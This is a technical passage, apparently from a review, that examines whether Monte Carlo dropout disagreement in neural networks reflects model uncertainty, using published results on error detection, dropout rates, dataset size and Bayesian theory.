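Where in the network the masks act matters a great deal, though it should not matter much if disagreement measured what the network has not learned. In *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned ELECTRA, a language model with 110 million weights and 37 dropout layers, on three classification tasks. They scored each uncertainty measure by error-detection AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 50%. The baseline is the model's plain confidence in one run with dropout off. The other rows show the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 20 passes and a dropout rate of 0.1.

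| Score | Active dropout layers | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | None | 79.7% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| Variance | Last only | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Mutual information | Last only | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 |
| Variance | All | +4.7 | +7.2 | +2.9 |
| Mutual information | All | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |

On every task, disagreement was worse than plain confidence when dropout was active only in the last layer, but better when all the dropout layers were active. The choice of layers changed mutual information by 7 to 13 points, more than the total advantage of Monte Carlo dropout over the baseline.

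Last-layer dropout leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the passes differ only in how they combine one fixed set of features, and their disagreement cannot reflect uncertainty about the features themselves. Verdoja and Kyrki's analysis suggests another problem with this placement, because they found disagreement most closely tied to the size of the output when dropout came just before the last linear layer.

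The results depend on how the masks are drawn, too. Shelmanov and colleagues also tried last-layer masks that favour units whose outputs are only weakly correlated. With these masks, mutual information scored 0.7 points above the baseline on sentiment and 2.1 above on paraphrase, but 2.0 below on grammar.

These results show that a network's disagreement depends on which layers use dropout. They do not show that disagreement is only noise, because noise unrelated to the model's knowledge would not have improved error detection by 7.5 points. Running time often determines which layers are chosen. Twenty passes with dropout active in all layers took 65.5 seconds on the sentiment test data, compared with 3.2 seconds for the last layer alone and 3.1 for a single run without dropout. In computer vision, *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) explores full dropout and three placements that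 need less computation: before the output layer, directly after the layers that extract features, and in the layers that turn those features into predictions.

In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work showing that Monte Carlo dropout beats plain confidence in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only when every dropout layer is active. They set up their own medical models that way without testing the alternative. The models could decline to answer the cases with the highest uncertainty. A score of 0 means that the uncertainty measure chose those cases no better than chance, and 1 is ideal.

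Variance across passes scored higher than plain confidence on predicting patient deaths (0.49 against 0.38) but lower on diagnoses from outpatient notes (0.28 against 0.40). On a task where each hospital record needs several diagnostic codes, variance scored −0.04, slightly worse than declining cases at random, while plain confidence scored 0.25. Activating every dropout layer may be necessary for a useful spread in these models, but it is clearly not sufficient.

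### A different rate at test time

The Bayesian derivation assumes the same dropout rate in training and in the later passes. Software lets users change it, and Luna, Luna and Figueiredo, in *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, measured what happens when they do. They trained one network with a dropout rate of 0.5 to predict median house values in Californian districts, then made 100 passes at rates from 0.1 to 0.9 without retraining it. Two of their test districts show the effect:

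| Test-time rate | District A (true value $39,800): mean | Standard deviation | District B (true value $178,000): mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $181,000 | $24,600 | $111,000 | $9,550 |
| 0.2 | $176,000 | $34,600 | $122,000 | $14,400 |
| 0.5 | $156,000 | $46,700 | $158,000 | $33,300 |
| 0.7 | $151,000 | $67,400 | $186,000 | $61,700 |
| 0.8 | $172,000 | $73,700 | $214,000 | $120,000 |

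The standard deviation for district B grows more than twelvefold without further training or a change in the input. The change in scale isn't uniform across inputs, so it also alters their ranking, which matters even to someone who only ranks inputs by uncertainty. District A looks more than twice as uncertain as district B at a dropout rate of 0.1, but considerably less uncertain at 0.8.

Luna and colleagues found that the error of the average prediction was lowest at dropout rates of about 0.4 to 0.6, around the rate used in training. A defender of Monte Carlo dropout can reasonably set aside results at other rates, because those passes sample from a distribution that training never fitted. The wide intervals at high rates also show that coverage of the true value is a poor guide on its own. At a rate of 0.8, the 95% intervals contained the true value for all four districts that Luna and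 colleagues tabulated, but the interval for district B ran from below zero to $449,000.

*Pushing the bounds of dropout* gives a reason to doubt that even the dropout rate used in training is special. It argues that dropout training fits many related models at once, and that the one with dropout switched off fits best. On a trained language model, the loss on the training data fell as the test-time rate was lowered, from 2.878 at the full training rate to 2.777 at half that rate and 2.731 with dropout off. On this view, the spread among passes is left over from a training aid that is no longer needed.

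On new data, averaging over masks did worse than a single run on handwritten digits but better on several language datasets. Most of that benefit came from smoothing, which makes the predicted probabilities less extreme. On one language dataset, averaging at the full dropout rate lowered validation perplexity, a measure of error in predicting words, from the single run's 60.9 to 58.5. Smoothing the single run's probabilities directly, with one adjustable number, lowered it to 57.5. These results concern the averaged prediction, so they leave open whether the spread among samples carries information of its own.

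### Networks that cannot tolerate the masks

If dropout masks damage the network, both the average and the spread of its samples are hard to interpret. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 language models with between 4 million and 355 million weights and tested them on 200 true-or-false items. Half the items concerned facts from short passages and half plausible continuations of everyday scenes. With a dropout rate of 0.1 at test time, a common training value, 10 of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. In the worst case, the accuracy of a RoBERTa model already specialised for answering questions fell from 73.5% to chance level (49.7%).

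Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately and then averaged the accuracies, so the figures may overstate the harm to a prediction averaged over passes. But when single passes are close to guesses, the spread among them mainly measures how badly the masks disrupt the model. Raising the dropout rate to 0.6 in different parts of the networks cut accuracy by as much as 27 points on the factual items and by only 1 on the everyday scenes. Caiado and Hahsler take this as evidence that factual recall is more fragile, but many of the models were already near 50% on the everyday scenes, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

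Many current language models have no dropout layers to switch on. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) adds dropout to Qwen and Llama, two widely used families of open models. It applies a rate of 0.1 to the outputs of the last four layers, makes five passes, and uses the resulting scores only as a diagnostic, not in training.

The Bayesian argument does not cover a network trained without dropout, because fitting q to the data means training under random masks. The simpler argument from the training loss fails too, since that loss did not penalize disagreement between masks, and nothing in it favored lower disagreement where data were plentiful. Disagreement in such a network measures its sensitivity to a disturbance that was absent from training. Disagreement may still be higher on inputs the network gets wrong, but only a test against known answers can show that.

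## The case for judging disagreement only by how well it predicts errors

Someone who has to decide which answers to check may not care whether dropout approximates a posterior. For that purpose, disagreement is useful if it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and useless otherwise, whatever its theoretical justification. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) take this view of robots that act when their uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise fall back on a cautious default. Such a robot uses the score only to rank its predictions. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gardoș (2026) asks whether uncertainty estimates are "operationally useful" and leaves aside whether they are Bayesian.

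### Measuring a ranking

Suppose a network answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets two wrong. The table lists the questions from most to least disagreement, measured by the standard deviation across passes.

| Case | Disagreement | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.60 | Right |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.60 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.118 | 0.60 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.114 | 0.60 | Right |
| 5 to 10 | 0.027 down to 0.021 | 0.95 | All right |

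Error-detection AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one error and one correct answer, in which the error has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Here, two errors and eight correct answers make 16 pairs. Both errors score higher than every correct answer except case 1, so 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.875, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

Coverage is the share of cases the network answers itself when it refers the most uncertain ones to someone else. At full coverage, the network is right 80% of the time. If it refers cases 1 and 2, coverage falls to 80% and accuracy rises to seven out of eight, or 87.5%. If it also refers case 3, coverage falls to 70% and accuracy rises to 100%.

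Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would change neither. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) splits the gap between a real system and one that refers exactly the cases it would get wrong into several parts, including ranking error. Simple calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match observed error rates, does not fix a bad ranking. Dropout's extra passes are therefore worth running here only if they rank the cases better than the network's ordinary confidence does.

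Raw results vary widely. Disagreement detected errors with an AUROC of about 0.89 on recordings of brain activity in *DRU-Mixer* (2026), while Monte Carlo dropout was near chance, at 0.54, on chest X-rays in *SpatialUQ* (2026).

Gaus and colleagues compared seven scores on first-person video, using a network that recognised seven kinds of activity with 63.5% accuracy. The AUROC was 0.666 for entropy from a single ordinary run, 0.660 for the variance over 30 dropout passes and 0.647 for dropout's predictive entropy. The variance and ordinary entropy led to the same choice between acting and deferring in 99.2% of cases. Two unrelated scores would lead to the same choice 82% of the time if each were used to defer a tenth of the inputs, and half the time if each were used to defer half.

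The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of score. Acting only on the most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Gaus and colleagues conclude that simple scores can be enough once a network is accurate enough for its errors to be ranked. That took about 33% accuracy on one dataset and 70% on another. By their standard, disagreement works in this network, but one ordinary run works just as well.

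### How pure noise can imitate confidence

One would expect agreement that close if disagreement were only noise. A two-class network computes a single number, the logit z, and converts it into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Now suppose that dropout adds random noise to the logit, with the same standard deviation s for every input, regardless of what the network has learned about it. If s is small, the slope converts the noise in the logit into noise in the probability:

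variance of p ≈ [p(1 − p)]² s²

With s = 0.5, the standard deviation of the probability is 0.125 at p = 0.5, 0.045 at p = 0.9 and 0.005 at p = 0.99. It falls 25-fold even though the noise in the logit stays the same. Mutual information, which is approximately p(1 − p)s²/2 under the same assumptions, also falls as confidence rises.

With enough passes, the spread from this noise ranks inputs exactly as confidence does, so both have the same AUROC. The ten cases above follow this pattern. A logit standard deviation of 0.5 gives a spread of 0.120 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.024 at 0.95, and the small differences within each group are consistent with a limited number of passes. Ranking the cases by confidence alone, with ties counted as half, also gives an AUROC of 0.875. A high AUROC therefore does not show whether disagreement reflects model uncertainty or dropout noise.

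In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) use models to predict whether a pupil will answer a mathematics question correctly. Referring the 20% of predictions with the highest dropout variance to a teacher raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Question difficulty, pupil ability and similar features explained at most 23% of the differences in mutual information, and Mitton and colleagues attribute the rest to model uncertainty that simpler methods cannot recover. But they did not include the model's own predicted probability among the features, so much of the rest could be ordinary confidence or dropout noise. They leave a comparison with the model's own rescaled probabilities to future work.

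Real networks do not always follow the formula so closely. In *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026), dropout variance peaked near a probability of one half, as the formula predicts, but its rank correlation with entropy was only 0.49 to 0.67. If the noise were constant, the correlation would be close to 1 with enough passes. Variance still correlated less with the network's loss than entropy did, at 0.30 to 0.53 against 0.84 to 0.89. This comparison favours entropy, because the loss on a correct prediction is a function of confidence.

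### Comparing inputs of equal confidence

A fairer test compares errors with correct answers only where the network was equally confident. Among the four cases with a confidence of 0.6, each error has higher disagreement than only one of the two correct answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. The six cases at 0.95 include no errors. In this example, disagreement doesn't help predict errors once confidence is known, even though its overall AUROC is 0.875.

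Matching on confidence also removes some noise that varies between inputs. Verdoja and Kyrki found that dropout noise grows with the size of the output. In a two-class network, noise that depends only on the size of the logit is the same for all inputs with the same confidence, so it cannot help rank them.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, used this kind of control on ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks. Five networks disagreed more on images from a new source than on familiar ones, but they disagreed almost equally on both when the individual networks' average uncertainty was the same. Abe and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for Monte Carlo dropout. They tested sensitivity to unfamiliar data rather than to errors, but their result shows that most of an apparent effect can disappear once confidence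 is held fixed.

Scores other than disagreement can predict errors well. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. When image pairs were sorted by the network's confidence and split into quarters, confidence ranked failures within each quarter at close to chance. A detector trained on the network's internal features did much better. On the more confident half of the pairs, 12.2% of which failed, the detector had an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.699 for confidence.

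### Gardoș's study of political deepfakes

Gardoș ran a test of this kind on Monte Carlo dropout, training two image classifiers, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-18, to tell real political images from AI-generated ones. The dataset had 4,000 images, half of them real and half AI-generated, with 600 set aside for testing. The uncertainty scores come from 20 passes per image.

| | EfficientNet-B4 | ResNet-18 |
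|---|---|---|
| Errors with 20 passes | 21 | 44 |
| Error-detection AUROC, predictive entropy | 1.0000 | 0.9923 |
| Error-detection AUROC, variance | 0.9995 | 0.9971 |
| Accuracy, dropout off | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy, one dropout pass | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy, 20 passes | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| Calibration error, dropout off | 0.067 | 0.138 |
| Calibration error, one dropout pass | 0.055 | 0.090 |
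| Calibration error, 20 passes | 0.072 | 0.139 |

The single dropout pass controlled for the effect of averaging. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was lower with one pass than with 20. Gardoș infers that benefits usually credited to Bayesian averaging may come from the dropout noise, which smooths the probabilities. The gain in accuracy is less certain, since EfficientNet scored 98.2% with either 1 or 20 passes in a separate series of runs. A single pass has no spread, so this control tests the prediction, not the disagreement among samples.

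Gardoș also varied the dropout rate at test time. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased ResNet's average variance from 0.0009 to 0.0041, while accuracy stayed around 94% and calibration error barely changed. This fits the critics' argument that the size of the spread depends on the settings. But the average variance was still 0.0004 at a dropout rate of zero, when all passes should have been identical, so something other than dropout must also have varied. The original ResNet-18 design has no dropout layers, and Gardoș describes keeping existing dropout layers but doesn't describe adding any.

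For the confidence-matched test, Gardoș sorted images into four bands by their average predicted probability of being fake. Within each band, he compared the error rates of images with high and low dropout variance, using either the two halves of the band or only its extremes. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Predicted probability of fake | EfficientNet-B4, halves | EfficientNet-B4, top and bottom 20% | ResNet-18, halves |
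|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) | 0.3 (−0.7 to 1.3) |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | 1.3 (−0.2 to 2.8) | 0.4 (−0.7 to 1.5) |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 1.0 (−0.2 to 2.2) | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.5) | 0.6 (−0.6 to 1.8) |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3.0 (1.4 to 4.6) | 4.0 (2.2 to 5.8) | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) |

Gardoș concludes that disagreement adds information only in the highest band and recommends it as a second check on predictions that already look reliable. The table doesn't quite support "only", because one EfficientNet interval for the 0.75 to 0.85 band also excludes zero.

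More seriously, these figures are incompatible with the rest of the study. Every image in the four bands has a predicted probability above 0.5, so the network classified it as fake. The only possible errors are real images classified as fake, and EfficientNet made just 9 of those and ResNet 25.

EfficientNet's AUROC of 1.0000 contradicts the table, which shows a non-zero difference in error rate between the high- and low-variance groups in all four bands. A single pair in the wrong order would have lowered the AUROC to 0.9999, so no correct answer can have had higher entropy than any error. At most one band can therefore contain both errors and correct answers. In any other band, the two groups have the same error rate, so the difference must be exactly zero.

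The mistake is probably in the band results, because another figure supports the perfect AUROC. EfficientNet missed 12 fakes and called 9 real images fake. If every error was less confident than every correct answer, 12 × 9 = 108 of the 90,000 pairs of real and fake images would be ranked in the wrong order. The AUROC for telling fakes from real images would then be 0.9988, which is the value Gardoș reports.

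The intervals are also too narrow. An interval of plus or minus 1.6 points around a 3.0-point difference between two halves requires roughly 870 images in the band, even if the low-variance half contains no errors. EfficientNet classified only 297 images as fake, and the whole test set had 600.

Even with correct figures, the bands would be too wide to rule out noise. Under the constant-noise formula, the variance at a probability of 0.85 is about seven times the variance at 0.95. Splitting the top band by variance therefore mostly separates less confident images from more confident ones, and the less confident images should include more errors. Between 0.55 and 0.65, the variance changes by a factor of only 1.2, a difference that the sampling error of 20 passes would blur. Pure noise could therefore produce the pattern Gardoș reports, in which the effect is strongest in the highest band.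 The study doesn't establish whether disagreement adds anything to confidence.

### Stronger tests

Researchers can fit a formula that predicts errors from confidence, add disagreement to it, and test whether it ranks new predictions by risk of error more accurately. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, using a network that looks for eight findings on chest X-rays. They made 30 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1 and tested the scores on 500 cases, or 4,000 individual predictions. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the standard deviation across passes raised it to 0.77, a gain of 0.023 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.033).

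Hauke and colleagues compared a fitted combination with unfitted confidence, but the lack of fitting probably matters little, because rescaling a single score does not change the ranking it produces. A more plausible alternative explanation is that some findings have both more disagreement and more errors than others. If one formula covered all eight findings, disagreement could improve the ranking by identifying the harder findings without identifying the harder patients.

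Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, used a stricter control, although they disturbed the network without using dropout. They asked a small language model 8,398 multiple-choice questions, then put the same questions to a copy with more coarsely rounded weights. They scored disagreement by how little probability the copy gave to the original model's answer. On its own, this score predicted errors about as well as entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.684 against 0.682, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.83.

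Adding measures of disagreement to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.008. To find the source of this gain, Khan and T shuffled the disagreement scores among questions from the same task with nearly the same entropy. This preserved any link between disagreement and confidence but broke the link between each score and its question. The average gain over 20 shuffles was slightly below zero, so the original gain depended on matching each score to its own question. On a model nearly three times larger, the gain was only 0.004.

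Adding random noise to the weights gave gains of up to 0.015, but the gains varied greatly between draws. Neither the rounding nor the noise was fitted to a posterior, so passing a confidence-matched test is not evidence for the Bayesian interpretation. It supports the weaker claim that, among equally confident answers, those that change easily when the network is disturbed are wrong slightly more often. Even this relationship disappears when the disturbance is too large. With the coarsest rounding, the copy was close to guessing, and one measure of disagreement was lower on errors than on correct answers.

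Changing the input worked better than changing the weights. When Khan and T reran the original model with the answer options in a different order, the AUROC rose to 0.732. For networks that label each pixel of an image, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for disagreement between predictions on altered versions of the input, and 0.722 for dropout. The paper suggests that dropout often disturbs the network too little to change a confident prediction.

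The language-model results of Shelmanov and colleagues are the hardest to explain if dropout disagreement merely repeats the model's confidence. With every dropout layer active, mutual information alone predicted errors better than plain confidence on all three tasks, whereas constant logit noise could at best match confidence. Dropout disagreement can therefore contain information about errors that confidence lacks, although the same network lost this advantage when only its last dropout layer was active.

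## Whether disagreement responds to the training data

Under the Bayesian interpretation, disagreement should fall as training data accumulate and should be higher for inputs unlike any in the training set. These predictions are more specific than success at error detection, which doesn't show that disagreement measures model uncertainty. Researchers also check newer methods against the first prediction. For example, *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports that its own method's model uncertainty falls as the training subset of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, grows.

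### Duplicated data

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proved that dropout fails an extreme version of the first test. Suppose someone trains a network with dropout, then trains again with two copies of every training example. As in Verdoja and Kyrki's small network, the copies leave the average loss unchanged, so the best weights are the same both times. If the dropout rate also stays the same, so does the spread of the outputs. The result holds for any network architecture and any loss.

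Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", since real datasets rarely grow by exact duplication. But in a Bayesian model that treats examples as independent observations, a second identical set is new evidence. For example, if ten measurements of a length are followed by ten more with the same values, the posterior variance should roughly halve.

The lemma assumes a fixed dropout rate, a loss averaged over examples and a fixed weight penalty. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation violates the last assumption. Their formula for weight decay has the number of examples in the denominator, so doubling the data should halve the penalty. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) make this point in a footnote in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

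In Verdoja and Kyrki's 500-unit network, doubling the data should halve the disagreement, but when the weight decay penalty is halved at the same time, the disagreement rises slightly. Weight decay holds the weights slightly below the values that would be best without it. A smaller penalty lets them grow, and the variance across masks grows with the square of the weights.

The appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies this to an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out half the time and the other slightly more often. The agent uses dropout for Thompson sampling, so it draws one mask per turn and picks the machine with the higher estimate. When the mask removes every unit that contributes to the better machine's estimate, that estimate is zero and the agent picks the worse machine at least half the time. With ten such units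 and a dropout rate of 0.5, the chance of drawing such a mask is 1 in 1,024 on every turn, however long the agent has played. Its losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of turns. If the posterior narrowed with experience, the mistake would become increasingly rare.

Osband and colleagues offer this bound only as an illustration, and it is tiny for networks of ordinary width. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units on increasing amounts of regression data. The spread of its dropout samples did not shrink towards zero, whereas a bootstrap, which trains several networks on resampled versions of the data, gave much more reasonable results.

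### Why the best dropout rate falls to zero

Gal had already asked what would happen if the dropout rate could change with the data. In *Deep Insights*, the sixth chapter of his thesis, he studies linear regression, where both the exact posterior and the best dropout approximation can be written down. His model has N examples and Q inputs, noise with variance 1, and a bell-shaped prior with variance 1 on each weight. With r as the dropout rate, the best approximation minimises

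‖Y − (1 − r)Xm‖² + r(1 − r) Σ m_q² s_q + (1 − r)‖m‖² − 2Q H(r),

where Y holds the targets, X the inputs and m the learned weights. The sum runs over the Q inputs, and s_q is the total of the squared values of input q across all the examples.

The four terms, in order, do the following:

- The error term penalises mistakes in the mean prediction.
- The variance term is the variance across masks, added up over the training examples.
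- The weight-decay term penalises large weights.
- The entropy term, with H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r), rewards randomness in the masks. H is zero when the rate is 0 and highest when it is 0.5.

The entropy term keeps the dropout rate near 0.5 when there are few examples. Unlike the entropy term, the variance term grows with the number of examples, so it eventually dominates and pushes the rate down.

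To find the limit, Gal divides every term by N and lets N grow. The weight decay and entropy terms vanish, leaving an ordinary regression loss plus a penalty on the weights proportional to r / (1 − r). This penalty can only make the fit worse, so the best dropout rate is zero. Every mask then keeps every unit, and the passes agree completely, as they should with unlimited data.

Gal's result is compatible with the duplicate-data lemma because the lemma assumes a fixed dropout rate, while Gal lets the rate fall. His model also supports the critics when the rate is fixed, because more examples then do not narrow the spread of a weight around its learned value.

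A correct limit does not guarantee sensible values along the way. The 500-unit network is equivalent to a linear regression with 500 inputs that always equal 1, so Gal's objective applies to it directly. With K units and an average target of ȳ, the best rate is very close to the solution of

Nȳ² / (K²(1 − r)²) = 2 ln((1 − r) / r).

The left side is the cost per unit of slightly more mask noise, and the right side is the entropy gained. For 500 units and an average target of 10, the solutions are:

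| Training examples | Best dropout rate | Variance across masks | Exact posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 3,200 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| 50,000 | 0.00005 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 |
| 100,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000000004 | 0.00001 |

Disagreement falls each time the training set grows, but not at the same rate as the exact variance. It is about 18 times too large with 100 examples, 180 times too large with 10,000, and more than 20,000 times too small with 100,000. The exact variance falls in proportion to 1/N, while the best dropout rate barely changes at first and then falls exponentially. This network is an extreme case because all its units do the same job, but it shows that the limit guarantees little about the size of the disagreement at any given N.

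### Learning the rate during training

*Concrete Dropout*, by Gal, Hron and Kendall, made the adjustable rate practical for deep networks. Training improves a parameter by following the slope of the loss, but a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, so the loss on a given mask has no usable slope with respect to the dropout rate. The method replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve:

z = sigmoid((1/t) (ln r − ln(1 − r) + ln u − ln(1 − u))).

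Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant such as 0.1, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The network multiplies each unit's output by 1 − z. With a rate of r = 0.2, u = 0.9 gives a z of 0.9997, which almost removes the unit, and u = 0.5 gives a z of about one in a million, which barely changes it. Because z changes smoothly with r, training can adjust the rate along with the weights. The loss includes the entropy term divided by the number of examples, so the term pulls the rate towards 0.5 less strongly as the dataset grows.

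Gal, Hron and Kendall largely agree with the critics about fixed dropout rates. They write that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to explain the data, and they call this a "degeneracy".

"Concrete Dropout" tests its method of learning dropout rates on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and disagreement among samples fell too. Gal's thesis reports the same experiment with final rates between 0.1 and 0.2.

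Disagreement fell only modestly. Gal plots its standard deviation on an axis that covers only about 0.6 to 1.1, so it can hardly have fallen by much more than half. Someone who fitted a straight line to 10,000 such points would know its height at the centre to within about 0.01. A large network can fit the points in more ways than a line can, so its posterior should be wider, but that is unlikely to explain a standard deviation about sixty times as large.

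On MNIST's handwritten digits, the learned dropout rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in later layers changed much less. In a simulated task where an agent balances a pendulum on a cart, both the rates and the disagreement fell from episode to episode. The agent's total reward matched that of an earlier agent with a fixed rate of 0.1, so the better uncertainty estimates brought no visible gain in performance on this task.

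Osband and colleagues accept that a learned rate improves the approximation with unlimited data. They object that *Concrete Dropout* does not guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference for a dataset of any given size. The calculation for the 500-unit network shows that both errors can be large.

Gal had a more basic doubt about using variational inference to set the dropout rate. Variational inference adjusts q to bring it closer to the posterior of one fixed model, so it makes sense for the dropout rate only if changing the rate does not change the model. In *Deep Insights*, he trained networks with four hidden layers at several rates and compared the variational objective with the log-likelihood on test data. For two settings of the assumed noise, the rates with the better objective also had the higher test log-likelihood. For a third,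 a rate of 0.5 had a better objective than no dropout but a lower test log-likelihood.

Gal suggests several explanations. Too little data may have let the prior dominate, and the correlation did return when he repeated the experiment with far more data. The prior or some constants in the objective may have been wrong. The last possibility is that the dropout rate is "not a variational parameter at all but rather a model parameter". Each rate would then define a different model with its own posterior, and a better objective at one rate would not show that q was closer to the posterior. Gal finds some support for this in an alternative prior that sets each row of weights to zero with some probability. Under that prior, the dropout rate follows from the prior and the learned weights, so the user can't adjust it separately. Le Folgoc and colleagues later took a similar view, treating the rate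 as a prior probability.

### New data at a fixed rate

Most users don't learn the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall wrote in 2017 that the vast majority of computer-vision models kept it at 0.5. We can't tell from the duplicate-data lemma what happens in these networks as real datasets grow, because new examples differ from old ones and lead to different weights.

The best-known evidence in dropout's favour comes from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). They trained large image networks with a dropout rate of 0.2 after each convolutional layer and made 50 passes per image. One network estimated the distance to every point in a photograph, and another labelled every pixel of a road scene. They trained each network on about 400 images, then repeated the training on half and a quarter of them. For the road scenes, accuracy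 is the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Training images used | Distance: error | Distance: variance across passes | Road scenes: accuracy | Road scenes: variance across passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5.76 | 7.73 | 57.2% | 0.00196 |
| Half | 4.62 | 4.38 | 62.9% | 0.00166 |
| All | 3.87 | 2.78 | 67.5% | 0.00136 |

With four times as much data, the variance fell by 64% for distances and 31% for road scenes. It would have fallen by 75% if it were inversely proportional to the amount of data, as in the simplest Bayesian models. The networks' estimate of the noise in the data stayed roughly constant, as it should, because more data does not make the inputs less ambiguous. So the strongest version of the critics' claim, that disagreement at a fixed dropout rate cannot respond to the amount of data, is wrong for deep networks. The results fit the simpler argument from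 the training loss, that training on more images makes the thinned networks agree at more points.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, covered a wider range, from 1% to 100% of CIFAR-10. They trained for more epochs on smaller subsets so that those networks would not be undertrained, and repeated each experiment five times. The mutual information from 50 dropout passes fell as the dataset grew.

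De Jong and colleagues found that with more training data, mutual information fell but the average entropy of the single passes rose, so the passes became less confident on average. If the noise in the raw class scores had been constant, this loss of confidence should have raised the mutual information. The result is therefore better evidence for the Bayesian interpretation than a fall in mutual information alone, which could also come from a network becoming more confident under constant noise. However, the longer training on small subsets may have inflated the class scores and the dropout noise along with them.

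They also tried a score based on the spread of the raw class scores across passes. It adds Gaussian noise with that spread to the average class scores, converts the results to probabilities and takes the entropy. For dropout, this score did not fall consistently as the dataset grew. It is a poor test of disagreement, though, because it can be high even when every pass gives the same answer. If every pass splits the probability evenly among the classes, the entropy is at its maximum. Ensembles tracked dataset size best.

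Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found a less consistent pattern when they varied the training set size and the width of networks with two hidden layers, using a dropout rate of 0.5 and 30 passes. On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data. On CIFAR-10, it rose and fell as the training set grew, and it was unexpectedly low for wide networks trained on few images, where model uncertainty should have been greatest.

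Ensembles of ten separately trained networks had the same "hole", so dropout noise cannot be the whole explanation. Training time may also contribute. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 regardless of dataset size, so networks with fewer images had fewer updates. Networks that have learned very little may agree because their predictions are similarly vague. De Jong and colleagues avoided this by training longer on small subsets. They found that a network trained on a simple artificial dataset underfitted without such an adjustment.

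Wider networks also had lower mutual information on MNIST for both methods. The one-layer variance formula predicts this for dropout. Fellaji and Pennerath had expected the opposite, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

### Between two clusters of data

Missing data is a harder test, because nothing in the training loss creates disagreement away from the training examples. Foong and colleagues consider an input that lies between two well-separated clusters of training examples. They prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot be much more uncertain there than at the clusters, provided that dropout applies to the hidden units and not to the inputs. The argument has three steps:

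1. Along any straight line through the input space, the total that enters each hidden unit rises or falls at a constant rate.
2. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The square of the result is zero on one side and curves upwards on the other, so it is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it.
3. The variance across masks is a sum of these squares with positive weights, plus a constant if the output bias is random. Such a sum is also convex.

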